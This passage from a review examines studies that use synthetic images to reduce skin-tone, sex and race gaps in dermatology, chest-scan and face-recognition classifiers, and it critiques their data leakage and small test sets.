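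The fourth method cuts out a lesion and pastes it onto a picture of healthy skin of another tone. It needs only one photograph of a disease, and the lesion keeps its real shape and texture. The lesion also keeps its original colours, so a red patch from light skin stays red on dark skin. The cut may also remove inflammation around the edge. Melanomas in dark-skinned people are more likely than those in light-skinned people to appear on the palms, on the soles or under the nails, and pasting a lesion from a light-skinned back onto a dark-skinned one does not teach a classifier about melanomas in those places.

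Doctors have seldom checked the quality of the synthetic images. *Generative models improve fairness of medical classifiers under distribution shifts* (Ktena, Wiles and colleagues, 2024) describes an unusually thorough check, in which three dermatologists each rated 488 synthetic images covering eight conditions. On average, they considered half of the images good enough for a diagnosis. For those images, their first diagnosis matched the requested condition 56% of the time. On real photographs of the same conditions, dermatologists' first diagnosis matched their colleagues' combined opinion 54% of the time. These figures cover all skin tones together, so they could hide poor quality in the images of dark skin. General-purpose generators may do much worse. Patient Care Online's *AI-generated dermatologic images show poor diagnostic accuracy, underrepresent skin of color* reports on a July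 2025 experiment that found both problems.

### Eight real photographs and 32 synthetic ones

In 2022, Sagers and colleagues used OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2 to edit photographs from Fitzpatrick17k. They chose three diseases and took 16 photographs of each, eight of the lightest skin and eight of the darkest. They kept the lesion and nearby skin, had the model redraw the rest from a short description, and selected the four most convincing results per photograph. This gave 32 synthetic images for each disease in each skin group. The dark-skin images all started from lesions on dark skin, so the method largely avoided misplaced redness.

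To create an extreme shortage, they trained a classifier for seven diseases on light skin only (types I–II) and tested it on darker skin, then trained another on dark skin only (types V–VI) and tested it on lighter skin. In each case, they compared adding only the eight real photographs from the missing group with adding those eight plus the 32 synthetic images. The table gives accuracy on each augmented disease, including neutrophilic dermatoses, a group of inflammatory skin conditions.

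| Disease | Trained on | Tested on (images) | Original photographs | Plus 8 real | Plus 8 real and 32 synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutrophilic dermatoses | Light | Dark (37) | 24.3% | 59.4% | 67.5% |
| Neutrophilic dermatoses | Light | Medium (119) | 31.1% | 39.5% | 41.1% |
| Neutrophilic dermatoses | Dark | Light (177) | 17.5% | 31.0% | 61.0% |
| Psoriasis | Light | Dark (77) | 75.3% | 85.7% | 85.7% |
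| Psoriasis | Light | Medium (192) | 49.5% | 55.7% | 57.3% |
| Psoriasis | Dark | Light (337) | 24.9% | 35.9% | 50.4% |
| Squamous cell carcinoma | Light | Dark (55) | 54.5% | 61.8% | 69.1% |
| Squamous cell carcinoma | Light | Medium (193) | 49.2% | 48.7% | 46.1% |
| Squamous cell carcinoma | Dark | Light (272) | 27.2% | 34.9% | 57.7% |

On dark skin, most of the improvement came from the eight real photographs. They raised accuracy by 35 percentage points for neutrophilic dermatoses, 10 for psoriasis and 7 for squamous cell carcinoma. The synthetic images added another 8, 0 and 7 points, or seven more correct answers out of 169. They helped far more in the reverse experiment, where they added about 164 correct answers out of 786 on light skin. One likely reason is that the classifier trained on dark skin had far fewer real photographs to learn from. The seven diseases had 347 images of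 dark skin and 1,284 of light skin. Sagers and colleagues did not test whether repeating the eight real photographs five times would have worked as well as adding 32 variations of them.

In each run of this design, only one of the seven diseases had any training examples from the missing skin group, so a classifier could also do better on psoriasis in dark skin, for example, simply by learning that dark skin means psoriasis. Some other results fit this explanation. When the researchers added dark-skin images of neutrophilic dermatoses, accuracy on dark-skin squamous cell carcinoma fell from 55.6% to 42.9%. When they added light-skin images of squamous cell carcinoma to the dark-skin training set, accuracy on light-skin basal cell carcinoma fell from 66.4% to 30.7%. A hospital that adds synthetic melanomas on dark skin should therefore add harmless moles on dark skin as well, or its classifier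 may treat dark skin itself as a sign of cancer.

Nor could Sagers and colleagues rule out that DALL·E 2 had already learned from the test photographs, which came from public online atlases.

### The benefit shrinks as real photographs accumulate

In *Augmenting Medical Image Classifiers with Synthetic Data from Latent Diffusion Models*, much the same team (Sagers, Diao and colleagues, 2023) then measured how the benefit depends on the number of real photographs. They generated 458,920 images with versions of Stable Diffusion, some fine-tuned with DreamBooth. They redrew the centre of a photograph, redrew the centre and then the border, or generated a whole picture from a text description. They trained a classifier to distinguish nine skin diseases, so guessing would be right 11% of the time. The training data had between 1 and 228 real photographs of each disease, with or without ten synthetic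 images for every real one, and the test set had 360 real photographs.

Synthetic images helped most when the classifier had 16, 32 or 64 real photographs of each disease. With 32, they raised accuracy by up to 13 points, even when training already included standard image alterations such as flipping, cropping and changes in lighting. With 228, accuracy changed by between −2.2 and +2.0 points, depending on how the researchers made the synthetic images, and no result was statistically significant. Using more than ten synthetic images per real one, up to 75, did not reliably improve results.

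They tested skin tone separately on Diverse Dermatology Images, where the classifier had to distinguish cancers from harmless lesions. They set aside 32 photographs from each skin-tone group and fine-tuned the generator on the other 560.

| Skin tone | Real images only | With synthetic images | 95% interval for the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light (I–II) | 73.1% | 80.0% | 1.2 to 13.1 points |
| Medium (III–IV) | 70.0% | 81.9% | 5.6 to 17.8 points |
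| Dark (V–VI) | 76.9% | 84.4% | 2.8 to 13.8 points |

All three groups improved, but a gain of 7.5 points on 32 photographs is between two and three more correct answers. The light-skin figure comes from a different editing method than the other two, which suggests the table shows the best result for each group. None of the gains remained significant after correction for multiple tests.

The researchers kept the test photographs out of the generator's training. However, the 656 photographs come from 570 patients, and they appear to have split the collection by photograph, not by patient, so some patients could have photographs in both the training and test sets. The collection is also balanced between light and dark skin, so the experiment does not test whether synthetic images can make up for a shortage of real photographs of dark skin.

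### Results from California to Australia

Ktena and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, had a much larger collection and tested on other populations. They had 16,530 labelled cases from a remote dermatology service in Hawaii and California, covering 27 conditions. They tested on 1,349 images held back from that service, 6,639 from Australia, mostly of high-risk conditions, and 3,900 from Colombia.

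Ktena and colleagues conditioned a diffusion model on the diagnosis and, in one version, on a personal attribute such as sex, age or skin type. They then generated equal numbers of images for each value of the attribute, keeping the diseases in their original proportions, and trained the classifier on three synthetic images for every real one. Balancing the attribute may help because it weakens misleading associations. If most photographs of melanoma show light skin, for example, a classifier may learn to use skin tone as a sign of the disease. The synthetic images may also be clearer examples. Clinicians had confidently labelled only five of more than 15,000 real photographs as melanoma, while the generator could make any number of typical melanoma images.

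The headline dermatology figures concern sex. After the researchers limited the rarer sex to 100 training images, adding synthetic images raised sensitivity for three skin cancers by 27.3% on the held-out images and by 63.5% on the Australian images. These gains are relative, so a rise from 50% to about 64% would be a 27.3% gain.

For each skin type, Ktena and colleagues compared the classifier's top-three accuracy (how often the right diagnosis was among its three best guesses) with its accuracy for everyone else, then measured how widely these differences varied across types. Adding synthetic images reduced the variation or left it unchanged. But they plot the results as changes from a baseline and do not give accuracies for light, medium and dark skin. They could not check skin tone in the Australian images, where the gains for sex were largest, or in the Colombian ones, because neither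 set had skin-tone labels. The finding therefore holds only for patients of the original service.

The generator was also trained on unlabelled images from the Australian and Colombian sources, which were not used to train the comparison classifiers. It may have learned in advance what Australian photographs look like. Ktena and colleagues give 6,639 as both the size of the Australian dataset and the number of test images, so it is unclear whether the generator's training data included the test images without their diagnoses.

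This cannot fully explain the gains on outside data, because their chest X-ray generator was not trained on any images from the outside test collection. On that collection, a classifier trained only on synthetic X-rays had an average AUROC 5.2% higher than the baseline, and the gap between the sexes was 44.6% smaller. On held-back X-rays from the original hospital, the gap between racial groups fell by 31.7%. That figure is less reliable because several racial categories were very small, such as 30 American Indian or Alaska Native patients and 31 people who had declined to answer.

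### Asking for darker skin

*DermDiff*, from March 2025, is a version of Stable Diffusion that takes a skin tone and a diagnosis as text. Its developers, Munia and Imran, fine-tuned it on Fitzpatrick17k and added the 60,000 images it generated to real training data. They tested two kinds of classifier, one that identified skin tone and one that separated cancers from harmless lesions. The test set was Diverse Dermatology Images, which neither the generator nor the classifiers had trained on.

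| Task and score | Training data | Light | Medium | Dark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin tone, accuracy | Real (Fitzpatrick17k) | 84% | 62% | 40% |
| Skin tone, accuracy | Real and synthetic | 67% | 60% | 50% |
| Diagnosis, accuracy | Real (Fitzpatrick17k) | 63% | 61% | 56% |
| Diagnosis, accuracy | Real (ISIC) | 76% | 69% | 76% |
| Diagnosis, accuracy | Real and synthetic | 71% | 77% | 68% |
| Diagnosis, AUROC | Real (Fitzpatrick17k) | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.51 |
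| Diagnosis, AUROC | Real (ISIC) | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| Diagnosis, AUROC | Real and synthetic | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.58 |

In skin-tone detection, the synthetic images raised accuracy on dark skin by 10 points and lowered it on light skin by 17. Accuracy across all 656 photographs fell from about 62% to 59%, though Munia and Imran call the loss on light skin slight.

The diagnostic accuracies are hard to interpret because most of the lesions are harmless. A program that called every lesion on dark skin harmless would be right 77% of the time. The classifier trained on ISIC images scored 76% and may have been doing little more than that. AUROC is more informative. On dark skin, it rose from 0.51, barely better than guessing, to 0.58, but with only 48 cancers in that group, each figure has a standard error of about 0.05. AUROC on medium skin rose just as much, so the gap between the best- and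 worst-served groups stayed at 0.20.

Munia and Imran also report gains on dark skin in some other test collections. Those collections had no skin-tone labels, so Munia and Imran used their own detector to label the images. The results by skin tone in these collections are unreliable because the detector had recognised at most half of the dark-skin photographs in Diverse Dermatology Images.

*A Generative AI Approach for Reducing Skin Tone Bias in Skin Cancer* (Shabu, Ansari and Aslam, February 2026) provides even less evidence about dark skin, because it gives no separate results for light, medium and dark skin. Shabu and colleagues started with 17,728 dermatoscopic images from ISIC, used pixel colours to pick out 1,407 images of dark skin, fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on them with LoRA and generated 808 more. After they added the synthetic images, validation accuracy rose from 85.5% to 92.1%,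 but AUROC fell from 0.977 to 0.948. The two classifiers were tested on different images, because the second validation set included synthetic ones. Shabu and colleagues acknowledge this and describe the test as a feasibility check. They also report no review of the images by a dermatologist.

The design has further problems. The classifier separated melanomas and moles from all other lesions, so each group mixed cancers with harmless growths. The researchers trained the generator on every dark-skin image before they divided the data, so its training data included any dark-skin images in the test set. The skin-tone labels are also doubtful, because the labeling method assigned 1,352 images to type VI and only 55 to type V, an odd pattern that poor lighting or dark lesions could produce.

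Shabu and colleagues tested a second task, tracing the outline of a lesion, on real images only. The overlap between the predicted and true outlines rose from 0.82 to 0.85, where 1 is a perfect match. This is better evidence that the synthetic images contained useful information, although the generator's training data may have included some of the test images, and each result comes from a single training run.

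### Children with rashes in Bologna

Most work on skin tone concerns adults, and much of it concerns cancer. *AI-Based Skin Disease Diagnosis with Non-Dermoscopic Images* (Bellatreccia, Calegari and colleagues, 2026) uses about 8,000 ordinary photographs of 273 children at a hospital in Bologna. The children had one of nine conditions, including scabies, chickenpox and several kinds of rash. Colour is especially important for diagnosing rashes, so errors in how a generator draws redness could do more harm with rashes than with moles.

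The researchers cut the photographs into small squares and calculated a skin-tone angle from the healthy skin in each. An algorithm then sorted the angles into six groups. The groups depend on the range of tones in this collection, so "dark" means dark compared with the other patients. Poor lighting could also put a light-skinned child in a dark group.

Only three of the conditions had any examples from the two darkest groups, and these came from at most four or five children per disease. The team fine-tuned Stable Diffusion with DreamBooth for each condition and group, using 14 to 29 image squares each time. They tried adding enough synthetic images to bring each dark group up to the size of the smallest of the four lighter groups, to about a sixth of the total, or to the size of the largest lighter group.

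| Synthetic images added | Dark | Brown | Tan | Intermediate | Light | Very light |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.2% | 90.9% | 91.3% | 89.8% | 89.5% | 91.6% |
| To match the smallest group | 91.9% | 91.0% | 91.1% | 91.1% | 89.7% | 90.2% |
| To a sixth of the total | 90.7% | 88.9% | 90.8% | 89.2% | 89.0% | 89.0% |
| To match the largest group | 90.7% | 91.5% | 90.7% | 90.0% | 89.0% | 90.8% |

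The groups scored almost the same to begin with, which left little room for improvement. The smallest addition of synthetic images helped most. It raised accuracy on the darkest group by 1.7 points and made error rates more equal between the two darkest groups and the rest, from 0.65 to 0.76 on a measure where 1 is perfectly equal.

Squares from the same child could appear in both the training and test sets. The generator could therefore have learned from the same few dark-skinned children used to test the classifier, and the classifier may have recognised the children rather than their diseases. Bellatreccia and colleagues say they had too few patients to split the sets by child and ask readers to treat the results with caution. They suggest darkening photographs of light-skinned children in future work, but warn that the same disease can look different on different skin tones.

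### Moving lesions onto other skin

*Controllable Generation of Diverse Dermatological Imagery for Fair and Efficient Malignancy Classification* (Carrión and Norouzi, July 2026) describes cgDDI, a system that combines most of these techniques. Carrión and Norouzi started from the Diverse Dermatology Images dataset, which has only one photograph for 25 of the 65 diseases they distinguish.

They first used an image model to erase the lesion from each of 334 photographs and kept the 309 most believable pictures of healthy skin. They then pasted each of the 334 lesions onto each healthy picture and discarded the 22% of results in which the lesion was too close to the edge of the skin or otherwise unsuitably placed, leaving 80,427 images. Finally, they fine-tuned Stable Diffusion for individual diseases and used it to draw each disease on the healthy pictures in a light, medium or dark skin tone,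 which produced another 185,400 images.

The project's code page, *cgDDI* (hectorcarrion, 2026), lists the main results by skin tone. The table also includes results for individual parts of the system. PatchAlign, an earlier method, trains on real photographs and links parts of each image to a description of the disease.

| Training data | All | Light | Medium | Dark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real images | 82.4% | 83.3% | 74.6% | 89.7% |
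| Real images, PatchAlign | 87.4% | 89.6% | 80.3% | 92.3% |
| Healthy skin and pasted lesions | 81.2% | 82.1% | 78.4% | 82.9% |
| Lesions drawn by the generator | 84.7% | 86.3% | 82.5% | 85.2% |
| All synthetic images | 86.4% | 88.9% | 84.1% | 86.0% |
| All synthetic, then real images | 90.9% | 93.3% | 86.4% | 93.0% |

Each of the five test rounds had 42 photographs of light skin, 48 of medium and 41 of dark. Training on synthetic images alone raised overall accuracy by four points but lowered accuracy on dark skin by 3.7 points. Pasted lesions caused the largest loss on dark skin, 6.8 points, perhaps because lesions keep the wrong colours when they are moved between skin tones. However, 6.8 points is fewer than three of the 41 dark-skin photographs in a round.

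Fine-tuning on real images afterwards brought the score on dark skin to 93.0%, 3.3 points above ordinary training. But Carrión and Norouzi followed PatchAlign's procedure in this step, so PatchAlign may be the fairer comparison. Compared with PatchAlign, the synthetic images added 3.7 points on light skin, 6.1 on medium and 0.7 on dark. The gain on dark skin amounts to less than one photograph per round. The clearest gain was on medium skin, where the classifier had been weakest.

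The system also made sensitivity more equal across skin tones. On a scale where 100 means identical sensitivity, it scored 86.6, compared with 69.6 for PatchAlign and 58.7 for ordinary training. But each round had only about ten cancers on dark skin.

The classifier's training set may have included copies of test patients' lesions on other people's skin. Carrión and Norouzi excluded synthetic images made from test photographs, but the instructions on hectorcarrion's code page apply this to the photograph onto which a lesion was pasted and do not mention the patient the lesion came from. The project also offers one fine-tuned generator per disease rather than one for each test round, and neither the paper nor the code page mentions retraining the generators without the test patients.

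This possibility makes the results for rare diseases hard to interpret. The classifier trained on synthetic images correctly classified five of six test photographs of diseases with only one or two examples, and Carrión and Norouzi take this as support for pasting lesions. But if a disease's only photograph is in the test set, no lesion of that kind should be available for training. Any success on such a disease must come from what the classifier learned about other diseases, from luck or from a leak.

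A hospital with private photographs also could not treat such images as anonymous, because the pasted lesion is a piece of a real patient's photograph and the healthy skin around it comes from another patient. The patients in Diverse Dermatology Images are already in a research dataset, but the 86.4% may lead hospitals to release such images in place of their own photographs.

### Simpler changes and new photographs

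Ordinary colour changes to training images can explain much of an apparent gain from synthetic images. Ktena and colleagues found this with microscope images of lymph nodes, whose colours vary between hospitals because laboratories stain the tissue differently. Combining synthetic images with random colour changes improved accuracy at a new hospital by 48.5% over a classifier trained with neither, but by only 3.2% over one trained with colour changes alone.

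Their skin experiments provide stronger support for synthetic images. Showing the classifier images of the rarer groups more often brought only minimal improvements, and standard image changes did not consistently make it fairer. None of the later skin studies compares adding synthetic images with repeating real photographs of dark skin. But Carrión and Norouzi included colour changes in all their training, so their gains are in addition to any from those changes.

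In studies that have compared the two, adding new real photographs usually helps more than adding synthetic images. In the nine-disease experiment by Sagers and colleagues, training on 32 real photographs and 320 synthetic images per disease gave 29.4% accuracy, while training on 64 real photographs alone gave 26.3%, a difference well within chance. Ten synthetic images therefore helped about as much as one real photograph, and only when real photographs were scarce.

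Carrión and Norouzi found a similar result when testing across collections. A classifier trained on real photographs from Diverse Dermatology Images correctly classified 60.5% of test images from a carefully checked part of Fitzpatrick17k. Synthetic images made from the same photographs raised this to 74.4%, while training on about 300 real photographs from Fitzpatrick17k itself gave 86.0%.

| Training data, tested on Fitzpatrick17k | Light | Medium | Dark |
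|---|---|---|---|
| Real, Diverse Dermatology Images | 66.7% | 47.1% | 72.7% |
| Synthetic, from the same photographs | 80.0% | 70.6% | 72.7% |
| Synthetic, then real | 73.3% | 76.5% | 54.5% |
| Real, Fitzpatrick17k | 86.7% | 82.4% | 90.9% |

Carrión and Norouzi describe a test set of 55 images, but these percentages fit a set of 43, with 11 of dark skin. The fall from 72.7% to 54.5% would then be a difference of two photographs. Accuracy on dark skin also fell with the datasets' roles reversed, from 87.5% to 77.5%, when they added synthetic images to real ones from Fitzpatrick17k and tested on Diverse Dermatology Images. That is a difference of about four photographs out of 40. Neither result is firm evidence of harm, but they don't support the idea that synthetic images improve accuracy on dark skin when a classifier moves to a new clinic.

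If the ten-to-one rate held for skin tone, thirty new photographs of dark skin would help the hospital in the example about as much as three hundred synthetic images.

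## Demographically balanced synthetic chest scans and faces

Results on dark skin often depend on two or three photographs. Chest scan and face datasets are much larger, and researchers have used them to compare two ways of combining synthetic and real images. One is to train a classifier once on a mix of both, and the other is to pretrain it on synthetic images and then fine-tune it on real ones.

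Most of these experiments use equal sampling, generating the same number of images for every combination of group and diagnosis. As with skin images, this helps only if the generator makes good images of the rare groups.

Suppose the hospital adds 900 synthetic images, half of them showing dark skin, to its 900 photographs. If it trains on both sets together, 480 of the 1,800 images (27%) show dark skin, but only 30 of those are real, and the generator's errors stay in the training data to the end. If it instead pretrains on the synthetic images, the classifier finishes training on real photographs. Only 3% of those show dark skin, so the classifier may lose some of what it learned about dark skin during pretraining.

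### The same chest scans in a different order

Ibrahim and colleagues compared the two approaches in the same study in which they audited a COVID-19 classifier for chest CT scans. They had 58,499 real training slices from 588 patients and generated 40,000 synthetic slices, 2,000 for each of 20 combinations of sex, age band and diagnosis.

As in the audit, they scored groups defined by sex and age band, ten in all, with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC). If TP and TN are the numbers of ill and healthy slices classified correctly, FP the false alarms and FN the missed cases, then

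MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

A classifier with an MCC of 0 does no better than guessing, and MCC can be low even when accuracy is high. Suppose a group has 200 slices, four of them from ill patients. A classifier that finds one of the four and raises one false alarm is right 98% of the time, but its MCC is only 0.34.

| Training data | Mean MCC of the ten groups | Worst-group MCC |
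|---|---|---|
| All 58,499 real slices | 0.784 | 0.172 |
| Balanced subset of the real slices | 0.728 | 0.204 |
| 500 real mixed with 40,000 synthetic | 0.696 | 0.157 |
| 40,000 real mixed with 40,000 synthetic | 0.852 | 0.31 |
| All real mixed with 40,000 synthetic | 0.852 | 0.33 |
| 40,000 synthetic, then 585 real | 0.805 | 0.524 |

With about 500 real slices, pretraining on synthetic slices gave a worst-group score more than three times as high as mixing the same synthetic slices with the real ones. Ibrahim and colleagues repeated the comparison five times with similar results. Mixing overtook the real-data baseline on mean score only at around 20,000 real slices, and it gave the best mean in the table with 40,000 or more.

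In the repeated runs, the worst group's score rose while the average of the other nine groups fell. The worst group gained at least 0.35 over the real-data baseline, which alone adds 0.035 to the ten-group mean. The mean rose by only 0.021, so the other nine must have lost about 0.016 on average. However, Ibrahim and colleagues also report a higher mean for this set-up, 0.83, and with that figure the other nine could have gained slightly.

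### Why the order can matter

In the smallest mixed set, synthetic slices outnumbered real ones by 80 to 1. Ibrahim and colleagues argue that the real slices were too few to correct the generator's errors when the classifier trained on both at once. After pretraining, the classifier trained on real slices alone.

A classifier with a single adjustable number shows how this could work. Suppose the best value is 0 for synthetic slices and 1 for real ones, and the error grows with the square of the distance from the best value. The value with the lowest total error on 40,000 synthetic and 500 real slices together is 500/40,500, or about 0.012. If training instead starts at 0 and uses only real slices, with each step closing 1% of the remaining distance to 1, the number would reach about 0.63 after 100 steps.

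The second stage also has to change the classifier only slightly, or the classifier will relearn the imbalance in the real data. Ibrahim and colleagues used a tenth of the pretraining learning rate and trained for only about 150 steps (15 passes through 585 slices in batches of 64).

In the example, if each real slice in the mixed set counted 80 times, real and synthetic slices would have equal influence and the best compromise would be 0.5. None of the 22 set-ups gave real slices extra weight in this way, so the poor result from mixing may come from the proportions rather than from mixing itself.

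The makeup of the synthetic pretraining data also matters. When Ibrahim and colleagues pretrained classifiers on synthetic slices that kept the original proportions of sex, age and disease, the classifiers did worse than the real-data baseline, even after fine-tuning on all 58,499 real slices.

### What the hundredfold saving leaves out

Ibrahim and colleagues describe the result as a hundredfold saving in real data, because the pretrained classifier used 585 real slices, 1% of the baseline's 58,499. But they had trained the generator on 62,829 real slices from 644 other patients, so the generator and classifier together used 63,414 real slices, 8% more than the baseline. They used another 22,397 real slices to select the best version of each classifier. The saving could be genuine for a second hospital that has few scans of its own and receives the finished generator, but training that generator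 still requires 62,829 real slices from elsewhere.

A more serious problem, which also weakened the audit, is that the test patients appear to have been among the generator's training patients. Ibrahim and colleagues describe using the generator's training set as the test set for these experiments too. The classifier's real training data included no test patients, but the synthetic slices could have exposed it to details of those patients.

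The overlap undermines the comparison between synthetic pretraining and the real-data baseline, especially for the worst group. Equal sampling draws thousands of synthetic slices for each rare group, but the generator may have learned that group from only a few patients, all of them in the test set. The comparison between mixing and pretraining is more reliable because both used the same 40,000 synthetic slices.

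The synthetic set may also have been less balanced than its labels suggest. In comparable sets, separately trained software identified the requested sex in about 85% of synthetic slices, but the requested age band in only 33% to 37%, compared with 20% expected by chance. Age may be hard to read from a single slice. But if the generator often produced the wrong age, requesting equal numbers in each age band did not produce them.

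### A cleaner test with chest X-rays

*Improving Performance, Robustness, and Fairness of Radiographic AI Models*, from August 2025, avoids both problems. Its generator, RoentGen-v2, was trained on the same roughly 67,000 MIMIC-CXR images as the real-data baseline, and none of those images came from test patients. The generator had one outside advantage, which was that it started from Stable Diffusion.

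The researchers took each radiologist's summary in the training set and requested a synthetic X-ray with those findings for both sexes and four racial or ethnic groups. Software checked the apparent sex, race and age in each image, and the researchers dropped requests that kept failing. This left 565,154 images, with about 156,000 each for White, Black and Hispanic patients but only 97,903 for Asian patients. The generator had been trained on 2,452 real X-rays of Asian patients. The requested age stayed within five years of the original patient's, so the set was not balanced by age.

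The table gives AUROC averaged over eight labels. The baseline and mixed classifiers started from ImageNet weights, while the pretrained one started from random weights.

| Test collection | Real only | Mixed | Synthetic, then real |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR (same hospital) | 0.772 | 0.770 | 0.798 |
| CheXpert | 0.700 | 0.730 | 0.732 |
| NIH | 0.661 | 0.696 | 0.726 |
| PadChest | 0.721 | 0.753 | 0.781 |
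| VinDr | 0.641 | 0.641 | 0.683 |

Pretraining came first or roughly tied for first everywhere. Mixing did little harm, but synthetic images outnumbered real ones by only about 8 to 1 in the mixed set, which fits the idea that mixing fails when that ratio is much higher. Fine-tuning on fewer than 10,000 real X-rays matched the full baseline, although the generator had already been trained on the whole training set.

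Replacing real X-rays with synthetic ones also worked fairly well. A classifier trained only on synthetic X-rays scored 0.756 on MIMIC-CXR, a small but statistically significant drop from the real-data baseline. It beat that baseline on CheXpert (0.715) and PadChest (0.753) and roughly matched it on VinDr.

The study grouped patients by sex and race, and separately by sex and age, then compared the best- and worst-served groups. The underdiagnosis rate is the share of patients with a finding on their X-ray whom the classifier labels as having none.

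| Test collection and groups | AUROC gap, real only | AUROC gap, pretrained | Underdiagnosis gap, real only | Underdiagnosis gap, pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR, sex and race | 0.149 | 0.149 | 0.260 | 0.210 |
| CheXpert, sex and race | 0.051 | 0.038 | 0.123 | 0.099 |
| MIMIC-CXR, sex and age | 0.110 | 0.104 | 0.614 | 0.519 |
| CheXpert, sex and age | 0.114 | 0.085 | 0.434 | 0.346 |
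| NIH, sex and age | 0.210 | 0.168 | 0.349 | 0.269 |
| PadChest, sex and age | 0.295 | 0.315 | 0.603 | 0.490 |

AUROC rose in 47 of the 48 subgroup comparisons, so the smaller AUROC gaps did not come from lowering the scores of the best-performing groups. Where the gap shrank, the lowest score rose more than the highest. On PadChest, every group improved but the gap grew.

Asian women in MIMIC-CXR were the only group without a clear gain. They were also the rarest group in the generator's training data, with 1,221 X-rays. The test set had only 166 X-rays of Asian women, so a modest gain could have gone unnoticed. Asian women did benefit on CheXpert, where the test set had 886 X-rays of them.

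The underdiagnosis gaps are harder to interpret. Some of the reductions are well beyond chance, such as the fall from 0.434 to 0.346 on CheXpert. But a gap can shrink either because the classifier misses fewer people in the worst-served group or because it misses more in the best-served one. For groups defined by sex and age, the synthetic-only classifiers had the smallest underdiagnosis gaps, despite lower AUROC than the pretrained ones. A hospital would need each group's underdiagnosis and false-alarm rates to judge whether a smaller gap is an improvement.

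### Smaller gaps with an uncertain cause

Rehman, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion-synthesized Chest X-rays improve fairness and diagnostic performance*, report much smaller fairness gaps after training with synthetic X-rays. They adapted Stable Diffusion to CheXpert with LoRA and generated about 84,000 images, 6,000 for each disease label. Only about a tenth of the images had demographic information, so the set was balanced by disease but not clearly by race.

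Their main fairness table compares two of their own classifiers with five other systems. The table below shows AUROC by race for one of their classifiers and three of the other systems.

| Classifier | Asian | Black | White | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CXR-CLIP with synthetic data | 0.895 | 0.888 | 0.902 | 0.014 |
| MedCLIP | 0.958 | 0.925 | 0.904 | 0.054 |
| CheXNet | 0.964 | 0.915 | 0.893 | 0.071 |
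| CheXAgent | 0.805 | 0.787 | 0.799 | 0.018 |

The classifier trained with synthetic data has a smaller gap between groups than MedCLIP but scores lower for all three. Its score is 0.009 higher than CheXNet's for White patients and 0.069 lower for Asian patients. CheXAgent is the only system it outscores for every group. The systems also differ in design, so these differences can't be attributed to synthetic data alone.

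A second experiment kept the classifier the same and raised the synthetic share of its training data from 0% to 100%. AUROC rose from 0.911 to 0.932, and the racial gap fell from 0.062 to 0.010. Rehman and colleagues do not give the groups' scores. If the overall AUROC is close to the average of the three groups, the worst-served group gained at least 0.035, while the best-served group's change was between a loss of 0.017 and a gain of 0.007.

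However, it is unclear which images produced these scores of 0.911 to 0.932. They are higher than any in the study's comparison of test collections, where the same classifier scored at most 0.858 on real X-rays and reached 0.902 on synthetic ones. If the fairness test included synthetic X-rays, the small gaps may be weak evidence about real patients.

### Recognising faces from balanced training sets

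Face recognition software has to decide whether two photographs show the same person, so training it requires many varied images of each person, real or invented. According to *Bias and Diversity in Synthetic-based Face Recognition* (2023), face generators tend to reproduce the demographic imbalance of their training data and may slightly increase it.

The usual fairness benchmark, Racial Faces in-the-Wild, has about 3,000 people and 6,000 pairs of photographs in each of four groups, labelled African, Asian, Caucasian and Indian. In half the pairs, both photographs show the same person, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. An accuracy near 80% on one group's pairs has a standard error of about half a percentage point, far smaller than in the skin experiments.

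In *The Impact of Balancing Real and Synthetic Data on Accuracy and Fairness*, Atzori, Cosseddu and colleagues (September 2024) tested whether using equal numbers of identities from each ethnic group would equalise accuracy. They used three generators whose existing datasets were mostly Caucasian, including one with only 252 African identities among 10,000. They generated more identities in the scarce groups until each group had 1,250, using software to judge ethnicity. The table gives accuracy in per cent for IDiff-Face, the generator with the highest average, and the standard deviation (SD) across the four groups.

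| Training identities | African | Asian | Caucasian | Indian | Average | SD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 real, unbalanced | 81.3 | 80.6 | 89.8 | 84.6 | 84.1 | 3.6 |
| 5,000 real, balanced | 68.1 | 71.7 | 75.4 | 74.4 | 72.4 | 2.8 |
| 5,000 synthetic, balanced | 72.0 | 76.9 | 81.2 | 78.0 | 77.0 | 3.3 |
| 10,000 real, unbalanced | 87.5 | 86.3 | 94.0 | 89.5 | 89.3 | 2.9 |
| 10,000 real, balanced | 72.7 | 75.9 | 79.4 | 79.2 | 76.8 | 2.7 |
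| 5,000 real and 5,000 synthetic, balanced | 79.5 | 82.0 | 85.8 | 83.8 | 82.8 | 2.3 |

Models trained only on balanced synthetic identities still scored about nine points higher on Caucasian faces than on African ones, a gap similar to the largest one with unbalanced real identities. They also scored lower on every group than models trained on the unbalanced real set.

Replacing half of the balanced real identities with synthetic ones worked better. All four groups gained between 4.7 and 6.8 points, and African faces gained most. But African faces still scored eight points higher with CASIA-WebFace, an unbalanced real collection, than with this mixture, even though only about 7% of CASIA-WebFace's identities were African, against 25% in the balanced sets. The quality and variety of the photographs evidently mattered more than the balance.

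### A smaller gap because every group did worse

The newer results appeared in July 2025, and Science News later covered them in *Can fake faces make AI training more ethical?* In *Investigation of accuracy and bias in face recognition trained with synthetic data*, Korshunov, Kotwal and colleagues (2025) requested 200 faces for each of 56 combinations of age, race and sex from two text-to-image models, Stable Diffusion 3.5 and Flux. They then made more pictures of each invented person with other models that keep the identity fixed. One of these, Arc2Face, was trained on millions of real faces.

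They compared the results with real datasets of about the same number of people. Science News highlighted the first synthetic row below.

| Training faces | African | Asian | Caucasian | Indian | Average | SD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real, WebFace | 81.8 | 84.2 | 90.1 | 85.1 | 85.3 | 3.0 |
| Real, CASIA-WebFace | 87.4 | 85.1 | 92.1 | 87.6 | 88.1 | 2.6 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5, four adapters | 74.6 | 74.6 | 77.2 | 75.4 | 75.5 | 1.1 |
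| Stable Diffusion 3.5, Arc2Face | 78.2 | 78.5 | 81.4 | 77.7 | 78.9 | 1.5 |
| Flux, four adapters | 68.3 | 71.5 | 74.1 | 69.3 | 70.8 | 2.3 |

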